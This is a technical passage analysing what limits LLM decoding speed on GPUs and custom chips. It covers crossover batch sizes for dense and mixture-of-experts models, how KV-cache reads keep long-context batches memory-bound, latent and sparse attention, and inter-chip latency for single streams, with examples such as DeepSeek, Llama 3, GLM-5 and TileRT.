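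Bytes don't account for all of the time, either. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) examined passes in which a model checks several proposed tokens of one sequence together, which also brings in extra experts. The paper estimated their efficiency by dividing the bytes for an ordinary one-token pass by the bytes for the checking pass. Actual efficiency exceeded the estimate by 0.06 for Mixtral, which has large experts, and by 0.37 for Qwen3-235B, which has small ones. Extra experts thus add less time than their size suggests, so the sixteenfold slowdown above is probably an overestimate.

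### Pope's rule of thumb

Reiner Pope, first author of the 2022 paper on PaLM and now head of the chip startup MatX, gives a rule of thumb in a 2026 blackboard lecture, Dwarkesh Patel's *Reiner Pope*. He says the batch should be larger than about 300 times the model's sparsity, which he defines as total parameters divided by active parameters.

His figure of 300 is the crossover batch size for a dense model. He multiplies the number of 4-bit multiplications a chip can do per second by the half byte that each weight occupies, then divides by the memory bandwidth. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so this equals *sR*/(2*M*). The GB200's value of 312 is close to his figure.

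Pope describes this hardware ratio as reasonably stable from the A100 to the H100 and the B100, though it rose between the first two. *Human-Less LLM Serving* gives A100 limits of 145 tokens per second from memory and 22,000 from arithmetic, which imply a crossover at a batch size of about 150, half the H100's. Since the H100, the 16-bit ratio has barely changed on Blackwell and has fallen on Rubin.

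Pope says that DeepSeek activates 32 of its 256 experts, which makes the sparsity 8 and the batch 2,400. His host, Dwarkesh Patel, gives the range as two to three thousand, and Pope then speaks of 2,000 sequences. Pope adds that operators usually choose a batch two or three times larger than the rule gives, because real hardware is less efficient than the roofline model assumes.

The DeepSeek figure is a slip. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 8 of 256 experts, plus the shared one. Pope may have been thinking of the ratio of total to selected experts, since he later mentions a router that picks "maybe 1 in 32". But his rule uses the ratio of total to active parameters. Earlier in the lecture he puts DeepSeek-V3 at 700 billion total and 37 billion active, a ratio of about 19. With DeepSeek's own figures, the rule gives about 5,400 sequences, or 11,000 to 16,000 after doubling or tripling.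 A batch of 2,000 to 3,000 suits a model with seven to ten times as many total parameters as active ones.

Filling such a batch takes a lot of traffic. Pope compares the passes to trains that leave on schedule, full or not. A pass starts about every 20 ms, roughly the time a chip needs to read its whole memory once, and includes whichever sequences are ready. At a batch of 2,000, this comes to about 128,000 tokens per second, which he estimates is a thousandth of the worldwide traffic of Google's Gemini. The corrected batch of 5,400 would need about 350,000 tokens per second. A large provider can reach that, but a small one would run DeepSeek-V3 well below its crossover and leave much of its chips' arithmetic capacity unused.

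Large providers also have a reason to make their models sparser. Dwarkesh and Pope discuss an older experiment in which a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters performed as well as a dense one with 1.3 billion. The sparse model needed about a quarter of the arithmetic but had to store far more parameters. With enough users, though, each read of those parameters serves many requests, and Pope considers the trade worthwhile until users run out or memory fills up. Greater sparsity raises the crossover batch size even when the chips stay the same.

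### Lower figures from hardware counters

*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) puts the crossover for a model's main matrix multiplications much lower, at 25 to 49 sequences. The chip was an H100 NVL, which has slightly less arithmetic throughput and faster memory than the standard H100. Its specifications give a crossover of 214 at 16 bits.

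They ran four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, one of them a mixture-of-experts model, at batch sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8. For each kind of matrix multiplication, they read two of the chip's built-in counters, which show how active the calculating units and the memory system are, each as a percentage of its maximum. They defined the crossover as the batch size at which the calculating units' percentage catches up with the memory system's.

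Arithmetic was not yet the limit for any of the multiplications with weight matrices at a batch of 8. The ratio of the two percentages was between 0.12 and 0.26, so Siavashi and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line to estimate where it would reach 1. They got about 25 sequences for the matrix that processes the output of attention, about 31 for the one that computes the queries, keys and values, and about 45 and 49 for the two large matrices that follow attention in each layer. The highest estimate is about six times the largest batch in the trend.

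The activity counter includes arithmetic that does no useful work. The H100's matrix instructions work on blocks of 64 rows, and in decoding each sequence supplies one row. With one sequence, the software fills the other 63 rows with zeros, which the chip also multiplies. For one such matrix multiplication in Llama-3-8B, the counter, averaged over the whole chip, read 6.9 percent, while useful arithmetic was 0.11 percent of the rated speed. The formula for *B*\* counts only useful operations, so it puts the crossover at a much larger batch size than an estimate based on the counter would.

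Equal percentages also don't prove that arithmetic has become the limit, because both can be well below 100. Siavashi and colleagues tested their extrapolation with a batch of 32. On Qwen3-14B, a dense model, activity in the main multiplications rose from about 12 percent with one sequence to 72 percent with 32, while the memory counter was at 36 percent. They took this to support the predicted crossover near 31.

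But a batch of 32 has an arithmetic intensity of 32 FLOP per byte, and the chip needs 214 to reach its rated speed, so useful arithmetic can't have exceeded 15 percent of that speed. Half of each block was padding. Excluding it would reduce the 72 percent to 36, which is still more than twice that limit, so the counter must also have been recording other activity. Waiting for memory was still the leading cause of delay in these multiplications, as expected at a batch so far below 214. Siavashi and colleagues describe the extrapolated crossover as "a diagnostic, not a predictor".

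The padding could still matter for a rate cap. A regulator who measured operations with this counter would greatly overstate the useful work behind a single stream. And if the cap were imposed by slowing the arithmetic circuits, a single stream would slow down sooner than the formula suggests, because the circuits take as long to process one row as 64. At batches of 1 to 8, the circuits were about 8 percent active on average, so with this software a roughly tenfold slowdown might be enough to affect the stream. Software that pads less could restore much of the margin. Siavashi and colleagues mention FlashDecoding++, which pads the batch to 8 rows instead of 64.

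## How the KV cache can keep large batches limited by memory

With long texts, many models never reach an H100's arithmetic limit, however many sequences the chip decodes at once. The crossover of 295 sequences includes only the time spent reading weights, and reading the KV cache can take far longer. This is the main technical objection to treating arithmetic as the limit on throughput, because if memory also limits large batches, a chip could lose some arithmetic speed without producing fewer tokens. The objection's strength depends on the length of the texts and the design of the model's attention.

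### Each sequence has its own cache

A batch shares each read of the weights, but the chip has to read a separate cache for every sequence. If the cache takes *k* bytes per token and every sequence is *L* tokens long, the memory time becomes

$$T_{\text{mem}}=\frac{sN+BkL}{M}.$$

If comparing the new token with the cached ones takes *a* FLOP per earlier token, the arithmetic time is

$$T_{\text{arith}}=\frac{B\,(2N+aL)}{R}.$$

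In a very large batch, the time for reading the weights, *sN*/*M*, hardly matters. What remains is *kL*/*M* for the cache and (2*N* + *aL*)/*R* for the arithmetic, both multiplied by *B*. If the cache takes longer, adding sequences doesn't help. The two are equal at a context length of

$$L^{*}=\frac{2N}{kR/M-a}.$$

For Llama 3 70B on an H100, *k* is 327,680 bytes and *a* is about 2.6 million FLOP, so *L*\* is about 1,500 tokens. Below that length, the cache raises the crossover batch size from *B*\* to *B*\*/(1 − *L*/*L*\*). At 1,000 tokens, the crossover is about 900 sequences instead of 295, and at 1,500 tokens no batch is large enough to be limited by compute.

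Pope makes the same comparison in his lecture for Dwarkesh and agrees that a context twice as long as the balance point would halve utilization. Similarly, *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) reports that the arithmetic intensity of two small research models approaches an upper bound as the batch grows, and that this bound is lower for longer contexts.

### The intensity ceiling of attention

Each layer runs attention in many parallel units called heads. A query head turns the new token into a list of numbers, the query, and compares it with the stored keys. In older models, every query head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, *g* query heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head, which makes the cache *g* times smaller.

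Suppose a key and a value each contain *d* numbers of *s* bytes. For one earlier token, the chip reads 2*ds* bytes per key-value head. Each of the *g* query heads then does 2*d* FLOP with the key and 2*d* with the value, so the arithmetic intensity is

$$\frac{4dg}{2ds}=\frac{2g}{s}.$$

Batch size and context length multiply both the operations and the bytes, so they cancel out of the ratio. At 16 bits, the ceiling is *g* FLOP per byte, where *g* is the group size. Erdil gives group sizes of 4 to 12 for leading open models with conventional attention, so their ceilings are far below the H100's ridge point of 295 FLOP per byte. At *g* = 12, attention can use only 4 percent of the chip's rated speed.

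Erdil concludes that long-context decoding with these models is always memory bound, and that grouping alone would change this only with group sizes on the order of 100. One exception is software that processes several new tokens of a sequence for each read of its cache. Mixing long and short sequences in a batch can also help by giving the arithmetic circuits work during the cache reads, but Erdil expects only limited gains.

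### Mistral Large 2 at 100,000 tokens

Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters and a group size of 12. Its cache takes about 360 KB per token. At a context of 100,000 tokens, the chips must read 36 GB of cache for each new token in each sequence. The weights take up 244 GB at 16 bits, so the cache reads exceed the weight reads once the batch reaches about 7 sequences.

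From then on, batching saves little. Reading 36 GB of cache at an H100's bandwidth takes about 11 ms of chip time, while the arithmetic for the same token takes about 0.7 ms. Even an unlimited batch would therefore use only about 6 percent of the rated arithmetic speed. Erdil calculates that at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the cache reads alone cost $6.06 per million tokens.

### Memory can also run out

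The caches also have to fit in memory. Eight H100s have 640 GB, which leaves 396 GB after loading Mistral Large 2. That is enough for 11 sequences of 100,000 tokens, or about 1,100 sequences of 1,000 tokens. Schreiber's *Inference Performance from First Principles* calls memory capacity the hard constraint for large batches of long sequences. Once the memory is full, the server has to evict some caches, which shrinks the batch.

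A single chip's memory can limit a batch to a few long sequences. Siavashi and colleagues could run at most four long sequences of Qwen3-32B at once in the 94 GB of their H100 NVL, far below the chip's crossover batch size of 214 for weights alone.

Erdil thinks memory capacity rarely matters for efficient setups on Nvidia chips, because reading the memory becomes too slow before the memory is full. Reading all 80 GB of an H100 takes about 24 ms, so a server that reads its whole memory on every pass can't give each user more than 41 tokens per second. An operator who wants faster replies has to leave some of the memory unused. This holds for conventional attention, which reads the entire cache for each token, but an operator who accepts slower replies can still run out of memory.

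### A measurement with large batches

In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that large batches become compute bound. They used the serving software vLLM to run four models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on an H100 with 64 GB of memory. In the main tests, each request had 161 input and 338 output tokens.

Raising the batch size to 256 increased the throughput of Meta's OPT-2.7B from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second, a 34-fold gain for 256 times as many sequences. Detailed profiling of the smaller OPT-1.3B showed why throughput grew less than the batch size. Its attention performed only 0.5 to 1 operation per byte moved to or from memory at both the smallest and the largest batch. Attention's share of decoding time rose from about 5 percent to over 40 percent, while the share spent on weight multiplications fell from around 50 percent to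 under 10 percent. In all four models, attention spent more than half its cycles waiting for data at the largest batch.

This fits the formula well. None of the four models groups its query heads, so *g* is 1 and the ceiling at 16 bits is 1 FLOP per byte. For the largest, Llama 2 13B, *L*\* on a standard H100 would be about 110 tokens, which is shorter than the prompts. These models are an extreme case, because newer ones have caches many times smaller relative to their arithmetic.

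Memory bandwidth also explained only part of the slowdown. With OPT-1.3B, the chip was idle for up to 30 percent of the time while the main processor prepared the next pass. Two copies of the model on the same chip, each with a batch of up to 256, produced 34 percent more tokens than one copy with the largest batch, partly because one could run while the other waited. Llama 2 13B ran out of memory at a batch of 80, before its throughput leveled off.

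### Latent attention does more arithmetic per byte

DeepSeek designed its models to avoid this bottleneck. DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, in which each layer stores one list of 576 numbers per token, called a latent, and all 128 query heads share it. At 16 bits per number, the cache takes 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, or about 70 KB per token across all 61 layers, a fifth of what Mistral Large 2 uses.

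The smaller cache comes at the price of more arithmetic. Each head works with 512 numbers of content instead of the usual 128, which Erdil counts as a fourfold increase. The other 64 numbers in the list encode the token's position. For each earlier token, a head does 2 × 576 FLOP to compare the query with the list and 2 × 512 to collect the content, so the intensity is

$$\frac{128\times(1{,}152+1{,}024)}{1{,}152}\approx 242\ \text{FLOP per byte}.$$

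In *GQLA*, Meng and Pan (2026) compare this figure with the ridge point of the H800, a version of the H100 made for China. That ridge point is 295 FLOP per byte, so the attention is still slightly memory bound. DeepSeek (2025) classes it as compute bound, because the H800 slows down under load to about 865 trillion FLOP/s, which lowers the ridge point to 258. DeepSeek also rounds the intensity up to 256. In practice, the compute and memory limits nearly coincide.

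Meng and Pan's measurements on an H800 support DeepSeek's view. They ran the attention step alone for 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens, then processed two new tokens per sequence for each cache read instead of one. If memory were the limit, tokens per second should have doubled. With latent attention, the rate rose by only 4 percent, from 261,300 to 272,300. With grouped-query attention and 16 query heads per group, it almost doubled, from 74,700 to 148,000.

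A repeat of the test used the H20-3e, a chip with 15 percent of the H800's arithmetic speed but 43 percent more memory bandwidth. With one new token per read, grouped-query attention ran 35 percent faster than on the H800, while latent attention ran 82 percent slower. Some of the difference may come from how well the software suits each chip, but a shortage of arithmetic clearly slows latent attention and not grouped-query attention.

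Erdil estimates that, for a whole model, decoding with latent attention often becomes compute bound at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. At that length, DeepSeek-V3 does more than twice as much arithmetic for attention as for its weights. Attention still dominates the pass only in large batches, because each sequence's cache is 0.7 GB and the weights are 671 GB at 8 bits. The cache reads equal the weight reads at about 950 sequences, or at about 95 sequences when the context is 100,000 tokens.

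The advantage also depends on how the operator divides the model across chips. If eight chips split the query heads, each handles 16 heads but still reads the full latent, so the intensity falls to about 30. DeepSeek avoids this by keeping all 128 heads together when decoding. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) proposes a latent design that is easier to split.

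Meng and Pan instead expand the latent into eight groups of keys and values, one for each chip. They tested this with a converted version of DeepSeek-V3.1 on eight H20-3e chips and prompts of 16,000 tokens. With a batch of 40 sequences, output rose from 143 to 193 tokens per second. The expanded cache also took less memory per chip, so they could raise the batch to 72, but output rose only to 215. Each extra sequence added cache reads and a long prompt to process.

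### Sparse attention reads only part of the cache

Sparse attention reads less of the cache. In DeepSeek's version, a small component called an indexer scores the earlier entries, and the attention step reads only the highest-scoring ones. DeepSeek-V4 first compresses several tokens into one entry. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that at a context of a million tokens, the large V4-Pro model needs 27 percent of the operations per token and 10 percent of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needs. V4-Pro's cache is about 2 percent the size of the cache in a common grouped-query design.

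The cache of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is smaller still. Several layers share the same entries, and the model stores most of them in 4 bits. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the size as 890 bytes per token, not counting a small store of recent tokens. That is a 437-fold reduction from DeepSeek's first model. Each layer with sparse attention reads 512 selected entries along with the recent tokens. Extending the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the arithmetic per new token by only a quarter.

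The indexer still has to scan the whole context in some layers, so the amount of data read keeps growing with context length. But even if an H100 using 8-bit arithmetic read all 890 bytes for every earlier token, it would spend less time reading the cache than computing with the model's 16 billion active parameters for contexts up to about 60,000 tokens. It actually reads much less than 890 bytes per token, so the true limit is higher.

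Memory capacity matters more with sparse attention, because the chip stores many entries that it doesn't read on a given pass. Memory can then fill up long before reading it becomes slow, so Erdil's 24 ms argument no longer applies. DeepSeek had this problem with V3.2, which used sparse attention. The cache for a single 128,000-token request took up about 9.4 GB at 16 bits, and DeepSeek's *A Deep Dive Into The Flash MLA FP8 Decoding Kernel on Hopper* (2025) warns that the resulting small batches could leave chips underused. DeepSeek addressed this by storing the cache in 8 bits.

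Closed models may have similarly small caches. Google charges 50 percent more for Gemini 3.1 when the context exceeds 200,000 tokens, and Pope takes this as a rough sign of the length at which reading the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic. Assuming 100 billion active parameters, he estimates that the cache takes up just under 2 KB per token. This is weak evidence because companies can have other reasons for their prices, but DeepSeek's 890 bytes per token shows that a cache that small is feasible.

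### Which batches can reach the arithmetic limit

The table shows how much of an H100's rated arithmetic speed an unlimited batch could use, with arithmetic and caches at 16 bits.

| Model | Attention | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 70B | grouped-query, *g* = 8 | 100% | 17% | 4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | grouped-query, *g* = 12 | 100% | 27% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | latent | 100% | 100% | 85% |

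At 1,000 tokens of context per sequence, all three models can reach the arithmetic limit if there are enough requests to batch. Llama 3 70B needs about 900 sequences. The model's weights and the sequences' KV caches together take about 435 GB, which fits on eight H100s. Mistral Large 2 needs about 500 sequences, and DeepSeek-V3 needs more than 5,000.

For sequences of 10,000 tokens or more, only latent or sparse attention gets a batch close to the chip's arithmetic limit. A batch of 100,000-token sequences on Mistral Large 2 would run just as fast on a chip with a tenth of the H100's arithmetic speed, while a large enough batch on DeepSeek-V3 would slow down if the chip lost about 15 percent of that speed.

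## What limits the speed of a single stream

On a large server, the speed of a single stream depends more on delays than on arithmetic or memory bandwidth. Dividing a model among more chips shortens the time needed to read its weights, but the chips then have to exchange results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes longer as the group grows. In 2026, an eight-chip server generated almost 500 tokens per second for one user while using about 0.1 percent of its rated arithmetic speed.

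### Why more chips stop helping

When several chips share a model, each reads only its own part of the weights, so after a matrix multiplication it has only part of the result. The chips must add their parts together and distribute the sum, a step called an all-reduce, before the next multiplication can start.

For one sequence, the messages between chips are tiny. A list of 8,192 16-bit numbers takes up 16 KB, which a fast link between H100s can carry in about 0.04 microseconds. Starting the transfer and getting it to the next chip takes about one microsecond at best, so more bandwidth would barely help.

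Erdil starts from an argument that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt made in 2022. If messages between chips took no time, an operator could make one stream four times as fast by using eight times as many chips at half the utilization, and could repeat this indefinitely. Erdil uses a formula for the time per token to explain why nobody does this.

### The formula, term by term

For a dense model with short texts on *C* chips, the time for one pass is

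$$T=2h\left(\sqrt{C}-1\right)+\max\left(\frac{sN}{CM},\;\frac{2NB}{CR}\right).$$

The second term contains the maximum of the two times from the roofline model, each divided by the number of chips, *C*. As before, *N* is the number of parameters, *s* the bytes per weight, *B* the batch size, *M* the memory bandwidth of one chip and *R* its rated speed. For a single stream on H100s, reading the weights takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic, so the maximum is *sN*/(*CM*).

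The first term is the time spent waiting for messages. In it, *h* is the number of layers times the number of all-reduces per layer times the delay of one hop between neighboring chips. Erdil counts four all-reduces per layer, one after each matrix multiplication that has to wait for the previous one, and uses a delay of one microsecond per hop. For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, *h* is 80 × 4 × 1 microsecond, or 0.32 ms.

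The square root comes from how operators split the matrices. With many chips, the best method is to slice each matrix both horizontally and vertically, so that only about √*C* chips have to combine any one result. If these chips form a ring, the data goes around it almost twice, once to add up the parts and once to distribute the sum, which takes 2(√*C* − 1) hops.

Adding chips therefore reduces one term and increases the other. The next table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights and Erdil's bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes per second.

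| H100s | Reading weights (ms) | Waiting for messages (ms) | Total (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 21.5 | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 235 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 194 |
| 256 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 102 |

By this formula, 256 chips would serve one user more slowly than eight. Erdil notes that very large groups would use a tree-shaped layout instead of a ring, which shortens delays, so the last row understates the speed. The speed still peaks at some number of chips.

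### The best number of chips

To find the peak, let *W* = *sN*/*M* be the time one chip would need to read the whole model. Setting the derivative of *T* with respect to *C* to zero gives

$$\frac{h}{\sqrt{C}}=\frac{W}{C^{2}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad C^{*}=\left(\frac{W}{h}\right)^{2/3}.$$

For Llama 3 70B, *W* is 42.4 ms, about 133 times *h*, and the best number of chips is 26. Inserting *C*\* into the formula gives the shortest possible time per token,

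$$T_{\min}=3\,h^{2/3}\,W^{1/3}-2h.$$

At the optimum, reading the weights takes *h*√*C*\*, while waiting for messages takes 2*h*(√*C*\* − 1). In a large group, the wait is therefore nearly twice as long as the reading. Arithmetic for the 70-billion-parameter model on 26 chips takes about 0.005 ms. Even if it took a hundred times longer, or 0.5 ms, it would still fit within the 1.6 ms spent reading the weights.

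When *h* is small compared with *W*, the last term hardly matters and the time per token is roughly proportional to the cube root of *W*. Doubling the memory bandwidth then shortens the time per token by only about a fifth, while halving the delay per hop shortens it by more than a third.

Erdil concludes that doubling memory bandwidth alone cuts the delay by around 20 percent or less for short texts. This holds for operators who already use close to the best number of chips. With only eight chips in the example above, reading the weights accounts for most of the 6.5 ms, and doubling the bandwidth would cut the total by about 40 percent. Bandwidth also matters more for long texts with conventional attention, because the chips must also read the KV cache.

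The formula also gives a rule of thumb for dense models, which tend to have more layers as they get larger. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the parameter count, the time per token grows with the square root of the parameter count. Pope and his colleagues measured best times of 4, 13 and 32 ms per token for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Starting from the 4 ms, the rule predicts 11 and 33 ms for the larger two.

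### Erdil's predictions for H100s

The simple formula overestimates speed because it leaves out the fixed delay in starting each operation. Erdil's full model adds a base delay of 6.8 microseconds for each all-reduce and about 4 microseconds for launching each matrix multiplication. In an 80-layer model with four of each per layer, these delays add up to 3.5 ms per pass, which would keep a stream below 290 passes per second even with infinitely fast memory. Erdil's model also assumes that chips sustain only 75 percent of their stated memory bandwidth and 70 percent of their stated arithmetic speed.

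On the other hand, the full model allows speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Erdil uses Llama 3 8B as the small model and assumes that the large one accepts each proposed token with a probability of 80 percent. These are the highest speeds the model predicted in 2025 for one stream, regardless of cost:

| Model | H100s | Weights | Tokens per second |
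|---|---:|---|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 | 8-bit | 215 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 125 | 16-bit | 199 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 8-bit | 189 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 8-bit | 122 |
| GPT-4 (reported design) | 460 | 16-bit | 106 |

DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but runs faster on fewer chips. At a batch size of one, the chips read only DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters for each token, while they must read all 405 billion for Llama, which is a dense model. Splitting a model across chips by expert also takes much less communication than slicing every matrix.

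The model predicts that single-stream speed rises slowly from one chip generation to the next. For Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights, apparently without speculative decoding, the predicted top speed is 105 tokens per second on V100s, 132 on A100s and 152 on H100s. The H100 has about eight times the V100's rated arithmetic speed, but its predicted top speed is only 45 percent higher.

Erdil checked the model against the speeds that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, listed for commercial providers in 2024. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second. The full model could account for that speed at the provider's price with speculative decoding, but not without it, even with 8-bit weights.

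### GLM-5 on eight B200s

By August 2026, measured speeds had passed these predictions, though on newer chips. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) reports benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis of GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters. The model ran at a batch size of one on a server with eight B200s, using TileRT, decoding software designed to make a single stream as fast as possible.

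With 8-bit weights, a prompt of about 1,000 tokens and an answer of the same length, the stream ran at 494 tokens per second. With a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, it ran at 340. Conventional software with 8-bit weights reached at best 136 on the short prompt and 114 on the long one. With 4-bit weights, which halve the weight data to be read, it reached 256 and 181.

The eight B200s can together read 64 terabytes per second. Shan and colleagues put the weights needed for each token at 42 GB in 8-bit form, so memory bandwidth alone would allow

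$$\frac{64\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes/s}}{42\times10^{9}\ \text{bytes}}\approx 1{,}500\ \text{tokens per second}.$$

The article's figure for this server, 3,047 tokens per second, is for 4-bit weights, so it doesn't apply to the 8-bit runs. TileRT's 494 tokens per second is about a third of the 8-bit bound.

The arithmetic is much further from its limit. At 8 bits, 42 GB corresponds to 42 billion active parameters. (vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) gives 40 billion for the successor, GLM-5.2.) Each token therefore takes about 84 billion FLOP, and the stream needs

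$$494\times 84\times10^{9}\approx 4.1\times10^{13}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

A B200's rated speed at 8 bits is about 4,500 trillion FLOP/s, which gives 3.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole server. The stream used a little over 0.1 percent of that. At its rated speed, the server could do the arithmetic for one token in 2.3 microseconds, but the user received a token about every 2,000 microseconds.

### Whether multi-token prediction was on

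GLM-5 has a built-in form of speculative decoding called multi-token prediction, in which a small extra part of the model proposes the next few tokens. Shan and colleagues say the best conventional results on the longer prompt used it, but don't say whether TileRT did.

Speculative decoding was almost certainly on. In July, vLLM (2026) and TileRT's developers published a recipe for GLM-5.1 that enables it. TileRT's February release notes claimed up to 500 tokens per second for GLM-5 with 8-bit weights and included a chart of runs with three proposed tokens per pass.

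The bandwidth bound assumes one token per pass, but multi-token prediction can produce several, so the 494 tokens per second can't be compared with the bound directly. In TileRT's tests of GLM-5.1, each pass yielded 3.2 tokens on average. If the SemiAnalysis run did equally well, the server completed about 154 passes per second, each taking 6.5 ms. The server also processed up to four tokens for every 3.2 it kept, which raises its arithmetic rate by about a quarter, to roughly 0.14 percent of the rated speed.

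A pass of 6.5 ms is close to what Erdil's full model implies. For eight chips in one server, his formula gives about 9 microseconds per all-reduce, plus 4 for launching the multiplication. GLM-5 has 78 layers, so four all-reduces per layer add 4.1 ms of fixed delay. Checking four tokens together requires reading 42 to 168 GB of weights, depending on how many experts the tokens share. This takes 0.9 to 3.5 ms at 75 percent of the stated bandwidth, for a total of 4.9 to 7.6 ms per pass.

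The close match may be partly luck, because TileRT avoids most of the launches that Erdil counts. But the result supports his main point that delays slow a single stream more than memory bandwidth does. It also suggests that conventional software, at 136 tokens per second, ran well below the speed the hardware allows.

The comparison between servers supports the same conclusion. The fastest conventional result on the 8,000-token prompt came from a GB300 system with 72 linked chips. TileRT was 1.9 times as fast on eight older chips, even though it used 8-bit weights and the larger system used 4-bit ones.

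### Kernel launches and synchronization

Conventional serving software divides each pass through a model into many small programs called kernels, such as one for a matrix multiplication and another for normalizing its output. Shan and colleagues count thousands of them. Each kernel takes time to start and finish, and it usually writes its results to main memory, so the next kernel has to read them back. This overhead is unimportant when a batch contains hundreds of sequences, because each kernel does so much work, but with one sequence it can take longer than the work itself.

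One common remedy, CUDA Graphs, records the whole series of launches once so that the main processor can replay it with a single command. But the kernels remain separate, so the chip still loses time and discards its on-chip data between them. Serving software can also leave gaps between passes. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the serving software SGLang, removed such gaps and made GLM-5.2 run 11 percent faster.

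TileRT instead compiles the entire model into one kernel that stays on the chip throughout decoding. Some groups of threads fetch data while others calculate or exchange messages with other chips, and intermediate results stay in on-chip memory wherever possible. Different chips can also do different work. For GLM-5.1, one of the eight chips selects which earlier tokens to attend to, while the other seven do the rest of the attention work.

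This approach makes TileRT less flexible. As of August 2026, a TileRT server could decode only one request at a time, and the public version supported only a few models. Its developers have to redo much of the scheduling when a model's design changes. *Running GLM-5.2 5× faster than vLLM* (abhishek.it, 2026) describes how an engineer got GLM-5.2 running in June, before TileRT supported it. It ran at about 480 tokens per second on eight rented B200s, five times as fast as vLLM on the same machine. But beyond 2,048 tokens of context, the output turned into repeated words because TileRT couldn't handle the model's new way of selecting earlier tokens.

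### Faster memory leaves a larger gap

Chen's May 2026 study, the source of the 27 percent figure for an H100, tested how the gap between bandwidth and actual speed varies between chips. Chen ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with 16-bit weights on four Nvidia chips, at four context lengths from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. For each combination, he timed 30 decoding steps for one sequence after five warm-up steps and took the median. Four of the 48 combinations ran out of memory on the smallest chip, which left 44.

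He then divided the time that memory bandwidth alone would require by the time he measured.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of bandwidth limit reached, Qwen-2.5-7B at 2,048 tokens | Median over all tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| L4 | 300 | 81% | 69% |
| L40S | 864 | 72% | 52% |
| A100 | 2,039 | 31% | 28% |
| H100 | 3,350 | 27% | 26% |

The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but ran the Qwen model only about four times as fast, taking 14.8 ms per token compared with the L4's 62.3 ms. A fixed delay of several milliseconds matters little when reading the weights takes 50 ms, but it makes up most of the time per token when reading them takes 4 ms.

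To test this explanation, Chen ran the Qwen model with and without CUDA Graphs. Over ten sessions, CUDA Graphs sped up the H100 by a factor of 1.259 (95 percent confidence interval 1.253 to 1.267). They sped up the L4 by a factor of only 1.028. Launch delays therefore matter more on the faster chip.

Chen attributes the H100's gap to these launches, but his measurements support only part of that claim. CUDA Graphs cut the time per token from 14.8 to 11.8 ms. The bandwidth limit is about 4 ms, so they removed 3 ms of a gap of about 11 ms. Delays between kernels on the chip itself, which CUDA Graphs don't remove, probably explain some of the rest. Chen also used general-purpose software, and a serving system tuned for speed would get closer to the limit.

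Software made an even larger difference on the L4. 4-bit weights and well-suited kernels cut its time per token from 62.3 to 17.4 ms, while another 4-bit method took 45.2 ms with the same chip and model. The faster method brought the L4 within 50 percent of the H100's best time with 16-bit weights, although the H100 would also speed up with fewer bits per weight.

This gap may widen with future chips. Shan and colleagues note that memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold each generation, while the delay before the first byte arrives has not improved.

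### Machines that keep weights on the chip

Cerebras and Groq build machines that address both problems. They keep weights in fast memory on the processor, and they plan data movement in advance to avoid most of the launching and waiting. Cerebras's processor is the size of an entire silicon wafer. According to Shan and colleagues, its CS-3 system has about 900,000 cores and 44 GB of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second, over 300 times that of the eight-B200 server.

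A speedup that large would be possible only if reading weights were the sole limit. Groq's earlier chips could each read up to 80 terabytes per second, 24 times as much as an H100, but in the 2024 data that Erdil used, Groq's service was generally only two to three times as fast as the fastest Nvidia provider. The cube-root rule predicts a factor of 2.9. Each Groq chip held only about 230 MB, so a model of 70 billion parameters with 8-bit weights needed about 300 chips, and data had to pass from one to the next.

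The lead is larger for dense models, which have many more weights to read per token. Shan and colleagues report that Cerebras serves a dense model of 70 billion parameters faster than any eight-GPU server could, however good its software. Without speculative decoding, memory bandwidth limits eight B200s to about 910 tokens per second on such a model with 8-bit weights, and about 460 with 16-bit weights.

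Ordinary chips have been catching up with custom chips on mixture-of-experts models. In June 2026, TileRT and the Chinese company Xiaomi announced that MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed, a trillion-parameter model, had exceeded 1,000 tokens per second on a single eight-GPU server. They described this as a first without custom chips. Reaching that speed required changes to both the model and the software.

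Such machines also have less arithmetic to spare for a single stream, as the Groq 3 LPU's crossover batch size of 4 shows.

### The price of speed

Some AI companies sell a fast mode with about 2.5 times the normal speed for about six times the price. Shan and colleagues take this as proof that users will pay for faster tokens, and think fast modes may also bring higher profit margins.

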